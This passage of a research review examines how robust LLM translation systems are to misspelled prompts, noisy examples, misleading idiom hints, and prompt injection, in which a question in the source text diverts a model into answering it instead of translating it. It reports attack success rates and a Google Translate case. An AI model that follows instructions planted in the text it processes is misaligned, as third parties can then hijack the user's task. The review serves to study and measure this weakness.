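Newer systems score higher on these tests but still have the same main weakness. *VCoT-SQL* (2026) reports a best result of 87.1% before the changes and 78.3% after, and altered databases again caused the largest drops. *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026) also found current language models unreliable when the same information was organised into different tables.

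*SQLStructEval* (2026) tested an even milder change, listing the same tables or columns in a different order. This changed the structure of the query that GPT-5-mini wrote most often for 128 of 200 questions, compared with 13 for Gemini 3 Pro. Two queries with different structures can return the same result, so these figures measure consistency rather than errors.

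## What happens when translation depends on a prompt?

A language model that writes database queries receives the question and the description of the tables as a single text. When it translates, the source sentence is likewise only part of its input. An older model such as OPUS needs little more than the source, but a prompt for a language model can have four parts:

| Part | Example | What can go wrong |
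|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Translate this from German to English" | Misspelled or unclear wording |
| Examples | A few sentences with their translations | Errors in the examples |
| Retrieved text | A dictionary entry for an idiom | A wrong meaning |
| Source | The sentence to translate | Typos, or text that reads like an instruction |

The network processes the whole prompt as one sequence of tokens, even when special markers separate its parts. It learns which part to translate and which to follow only through training.

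### Errors in the instruction

Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *How Important is ‘Perfect’ English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, damaged the instruction in the prompt but left the source text and the language names intact. They had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four open models with seven to nine billion parameters translate 500 passages for each of three language pairs: English to German, English to Chinese and Czech to Ukrainian.

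They started from four instructions that teams had used at WMT in 2024 and added errors to them. Some of the errors imitated those made by people learning English or typing carelessly, such as "Tranzlate dhiss" or "change lang". For comparison, another program changed characters at random.

Translation scores usually fell as the instruction differed more from the original. The correlation between similarity to the original and translation quality was 0.77 for random changes, 0.75 for phonetic spellings, 0.49 for ordinary misspellings and 0.18 for simplified phrases. These correlations measure how consistently quality fell, not the size of the drop. The choice of instruction mattered more than most realistic errors, and the best instruction for one model could be the worst for another.

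Schmidtová and colleagues read the low-scoring outputs and found that much of the loss came from the models adding more text around their translations, such as "here is your translation", a copy of the source or an explanation of word choices. Each model's translations stayed fairly stable. A person can ignore the additions, but a program that publishes the output automatically would publish them too. GPT-4o-mini was an exception because it added little, so a lower score more often meant a worse translation.

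Heavy errors also made every model write in the wrong language more often, as GPT-3.5 sometimes did after small edits to the source. COMET can miss this failure, for example by giving a high score to a Russian translation when the user asked for Ukrainian. The researchers used an automatic detector to identify the output language, and English comments around a correct translation could have caused it to misidentify the language. The problems of extra text and wrong-language output may therefore partly overlap.

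Models often translated correctly even when people could not read the instruction, as in "Reaajaky fgo trormm". In one failure, Llama 3.1 tried to decode the instruction as a cipher. The researchers suggest that training data contains many passages in which language names introduce a text and its translation, so the names alone are enough to identify the task. This makes an instruction much easier to recover than a source sentence, where a misspelled word may be the only evidence of what the writer meant.

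Newer models still translate better than they follow instructions. In WMT's 2026 competition, the texts came with requirements such as a glossary, a formal tone or a file format. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used another language model to grade the results from 1 to 5 in *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026*. GPT-5.5 scored at least 4 for translation quality on 94% of its outputs, but only 83% scored that high for following instructions. Their own system, built on a 14-billion-parameter model, reached 92% and 83%. The instructions contained no deliberate errors, so the results don't show how well GPT-5.5 handles misspelled ones.

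### Can noisy examples teach robustness?

A prompt can include translated examples, which often improve the output without changing the model's parameters. *Can Large Language Models Learn Translation Robustness from Noisy-Source In-context Demonstrations?* (Pan, Leng and Xiong, 2024) tested whether examples with noisy sources and correct translations help a model translate other noisy sentences.

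They used chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and chose the examples most similar to each test sentence. The character noise altered one character in 30% of the words. In Chinese, replacements and insertions used characters that sound like the original, a common typing error. The word noise inserted, deleted, swapped or replaced whole words. These are the BLEU scores for Baichuan2 with 13 billion parameters, translating from Chinese to English with five examples:

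| Examples in the prompt | Clean source | Character noise | Word noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8 | 12.0 | 9.5 |
| Clean | 25.9 | 20.6 | 18.1 |
| Mixed kinds of noise | 26.5 | 22.0 | 18.6 |
| Same kind as the source | 25.9 | 22.4 | 17.6 |

Most of the improvement came from having any examples. When the examples contained matching noise, the model recovered about a third of the points it had lost to character noise with clean examples, and the seven-billion-parameter version recovered a little under a quarter. Matching examples slightly worsened translation of text with word noise, perhaps because the model cannot repair a word that has been deleted or replaced.

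The results for social media posts are less encouraging. On Chinese posts, the smaller Baichuan2 averaged 15.4 BLEU without examples, 16.6 with one noisy example and 14.1 with five. Pan and colleagues had no clean examples of the same kind of text, so the gain from one example may have come from its style or subject rather than its errors. Their evidence that noisy examples make a model more robust is therefore limited to synthetic noise, and the effect is modest.

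### Wrong information in the prompt

Some systems look up difficult expressions and add what they find to the prompt. *Exposing the Cracks* tests what happens when the search returns the wrong meaning of an idiom. The experiment covered ten translation directions, eight into English and two out of it, with 200 sentences each. The Finnish idiom "kankkulan kaivoon" shows the kinds of hint:

| Hint | Text in the prompt |
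|---|---|
| Correct | down the drain |
| Correct, but out of order | drain the down |
| Literal | to Kankkula's well |
| Literal, with one noun changed | to Kankkula's house |
| Opposite | to good use |

GPT-4o-mini rated how well each translation conveyed the idiom, from 0 for the opposite meaning to 3 for the exact meaning. In a check on three directions, its ratings had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.92 with those of human linguists, compared with 0.32 to 0.57 for COMET. The average ratings over all ten directions were:

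| Hint | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Correct | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Out of order | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Literal | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| One noun changed | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Opposite | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Scrambled grammar did little harm, but a hint with the wrong meaning did a lot. The larger Qwen2.5 model translated idioms better than the smaller one without a hint, but no better when the hint gave the opposite meaning, so its extra knowledge of idioms didn't protect it. COMET missed the damage and gave the smaller model a slightly higher average score with the opposite hint than with none.

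Letting Qwen3 reason before answering made it more likely to adopt the wrong meaning. In one example, a French speaker said "J'ai la chair de poule" (I have goosebumps), and the hint in the prompt defined the idiom as feeling indifferent. Qwen3 identified the contradiction in its reasoning but concluded that it had to use the hint because the user had supplied it, and its final translation was "I feel indifferent, Andie."

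The researchers describe this as rationalising an error, but the model is also following the prompt. A client who supplies a glossary wants the translator to use it, and WMT's 2026 competition rewards systems for doing so. The prompt doesn't indicate whether the definition came from a careful client or a faulty search.

Misleading hints also hurt Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger commercial model. When the hint gave the opposite meaning, its rating fell from 2.4 to 1.2 in French and from 1.6 to 0.8 in Hindi. The smaller Qwen2.5 fell from 1.5 to 0.7 in French and from 0.8 to 0.3 in Hindi. Claude Sonnet 4 still scored higher, but both models lost about half of their rating or more.

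The researchers tried several remedies on the smaller Qwen2.5. The last one in the table needs no training. At each token, it compares the model's uncertainty with and without the hint, and ignores the hint when the hint makes the model less certain.

| Remedy | French, correct hint | French, opposite hint | Hindi, correct hint | Hindi, opposite hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
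| Training without hints | 2.4 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Training with opposite hints and none | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Training with opposite hints, correct hints and none | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Ignoring hints that raise uncertainty | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Every remedy that helped much against opposite hints made correct hints less useful. This effect was smallest when training included both kinds of hint. Compared with training without hints, training on both lowered scores by only 0.1 to 0.2 points with correct hints and raised them by 0.3 to 0.6 with opposite ones. The uncertainty test did badly in Hindi because the model was often confident in a wrong reading of the idiom, so a correct hint made it less certain.

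### Answering the source instead of translating it

A source sentence may be a question or a request. The right output for "What is the capital of France?" is the same question in another language, but a model trained to be helpful may answer "Paris". Researchers call it prompt injection when someone puts such text into the input to divert the model from its task.

Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, tested whether models would translate 817 factual questions or answer them. The source contained either the question alone or the question with a request to answer it instead of translating it. They counted an output as a translation if it ended with a question mark.

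This measure is crude, but BLEU can be worse. A good translation of a question about which films Australia still bans as offensive scored 23 BLEU, while a sentence that answered the question instead, saying that no films are banned, scored 39 because it shared more words with the reference.

How the failure varied with size depended on the model family and the prompt:

- Among the original GPT-3 and InstructGPT models, translation from English into German and French under the added request was best at a middle size and much worse at 175 billion parameters. Two later models of about the same size, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, reversed the decline.
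- Llama 2 got worse from 7 to 70 billion parameters when it translated into English without an example. With one translated example in the prompt, the largest model generally did as well as the smaller ones or better.
- In Llama 2's chat version, the middle size did worst.
- T5 and its instruction-trained version showed no clear trend.

One plausible reason for the decline is that a small model can neither follow the competing request nor answer the question well, so it continues with the translation. A larger model can do both, so it needs further training to learn which request to follow. The improvement in the later GPT models fits this explanation, although their training differed in several ways.

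Sun and Miceli-Barone also found that models failed more often when the source was in English. With the added request, 49% of English-to-German outputs ended with a question mark, compared with 63% of German-to-English outputs. The averages are not fully comparable, because the T5 models translated only from English.

### Newer and specialised systems

The same researchers gave a wider set of tests to the systems in WMT's 2024 competition. Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024), in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, used a language model to judge whether each output was a translation, an answer or something else. These are the results for plain questions and for the simplest added request:

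| Systems | Plain: translated | Plain: answered | With request: translated | With request: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language models | 92% | 6% | 48% | 46% |
| Language models trained for translation | 93% | 6% | 65% | 26% |
| Online translation services | 91% | 7% | 76% | 14% |
| Other submitted systems | 62% | 6% | 40% | 22% |

The general models included GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. They translated plain questions about as well as the specialised models, but were much easier to divert from translating. Training for translation therefore seems to help, though the groups also differed in their prompts and base models. The judge probably mislabelled some outputs as answers, since the specialised group includes conventional translation models that never learned to answer questions.

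The online services' lead almost disappeared in one of the more elaborate tests, where they answered 32% of the questions and the general models answered 39%. English wasn't always the weak point either. When the researchers used English text in tasks that should have had a Czech or Japanese source, general models translated it more often than the equivalent Czech or Japanese text. With the simplest request, the difference was 38 percentage points.

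Miceli-Barone and Sun report that better translation systems were more resistant to attacks, but the relationship was weak. A BLEU score 10 points higher on clean questions was associated with an attack success rate only 1.6 percentage points lower, and clean scores accounted for just 14% of the variation between systems. BLEU also does not measure model size.

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a broader test of competing instructions, also found large differences between models of similar ability. It gave 13 models tasks in which a lower-priority part of the input, such as the user's text or a tool's output, conflicted with the main instruction. The conflict lowered GPT-4o's average score from 92 to 70, GPT-4o mini's from 90 to 44, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 92 to 14. OpenAI had published a method for training models to rank instructions by their source, which may explain GPT-4o's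 lead.

Stating the order of priority in the prompt made no noticeable difference. The translation prompt in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) still includes a similar precaution, a rule against following instructions in the source. Zhang and colleagues' result suggests such a rule may not be enough, at least for the models they tested.

The problem had reached Google Translate by early 2026. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reports that the service's Advanced mode sometimes followed instructions in the text, while its Classic mode did not. *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a successful replication on 7 February. The service answered one question about half the time.

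Some readers of the post could not reproduce the behaviour, and others found that it varied by device. One reader who could not reproduce it noticed that "large language model" became "tall language model" after translation into French and back, and suspected that Google was serving them an older system. These reports show that the failure occurred in a recent product, but not how often it affected users.

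### Did larger models exchange one weakness for another?

There is good evidence of a trade-off between types of model. Systems trained only to translate have no other task to switch to, but some, such as OPUS, handle misspellings badly. General language models handle misspellings much better, but a sentence in the source text can divert them from translating. In the 2024 tests, language models trained for translation kept their quality on plain questions and followed the added request less often, so the trade-off is only partial.

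The evidence is too thin to attribute the declines to model size alone. The clearest declines were in GPT-3 and Llama 2, and a single example or later training removed them. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models scored higher than smaller ones even when instructions conflicted, but in most model families the gap between scores with conflicting and compatible instructions widened with size. As in the comparison of mT5 with mBERT, this may only mean that the higher-scoring models had more points to lose.

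None of these comparisons by size includes a model from 2026, and none tests the same models on both misspelled sources and sources that contain instructions. Running both tests on several sizes of one recent model family would show whether models become more vulnerable to instructions in the source as they become more robust to misspellings.
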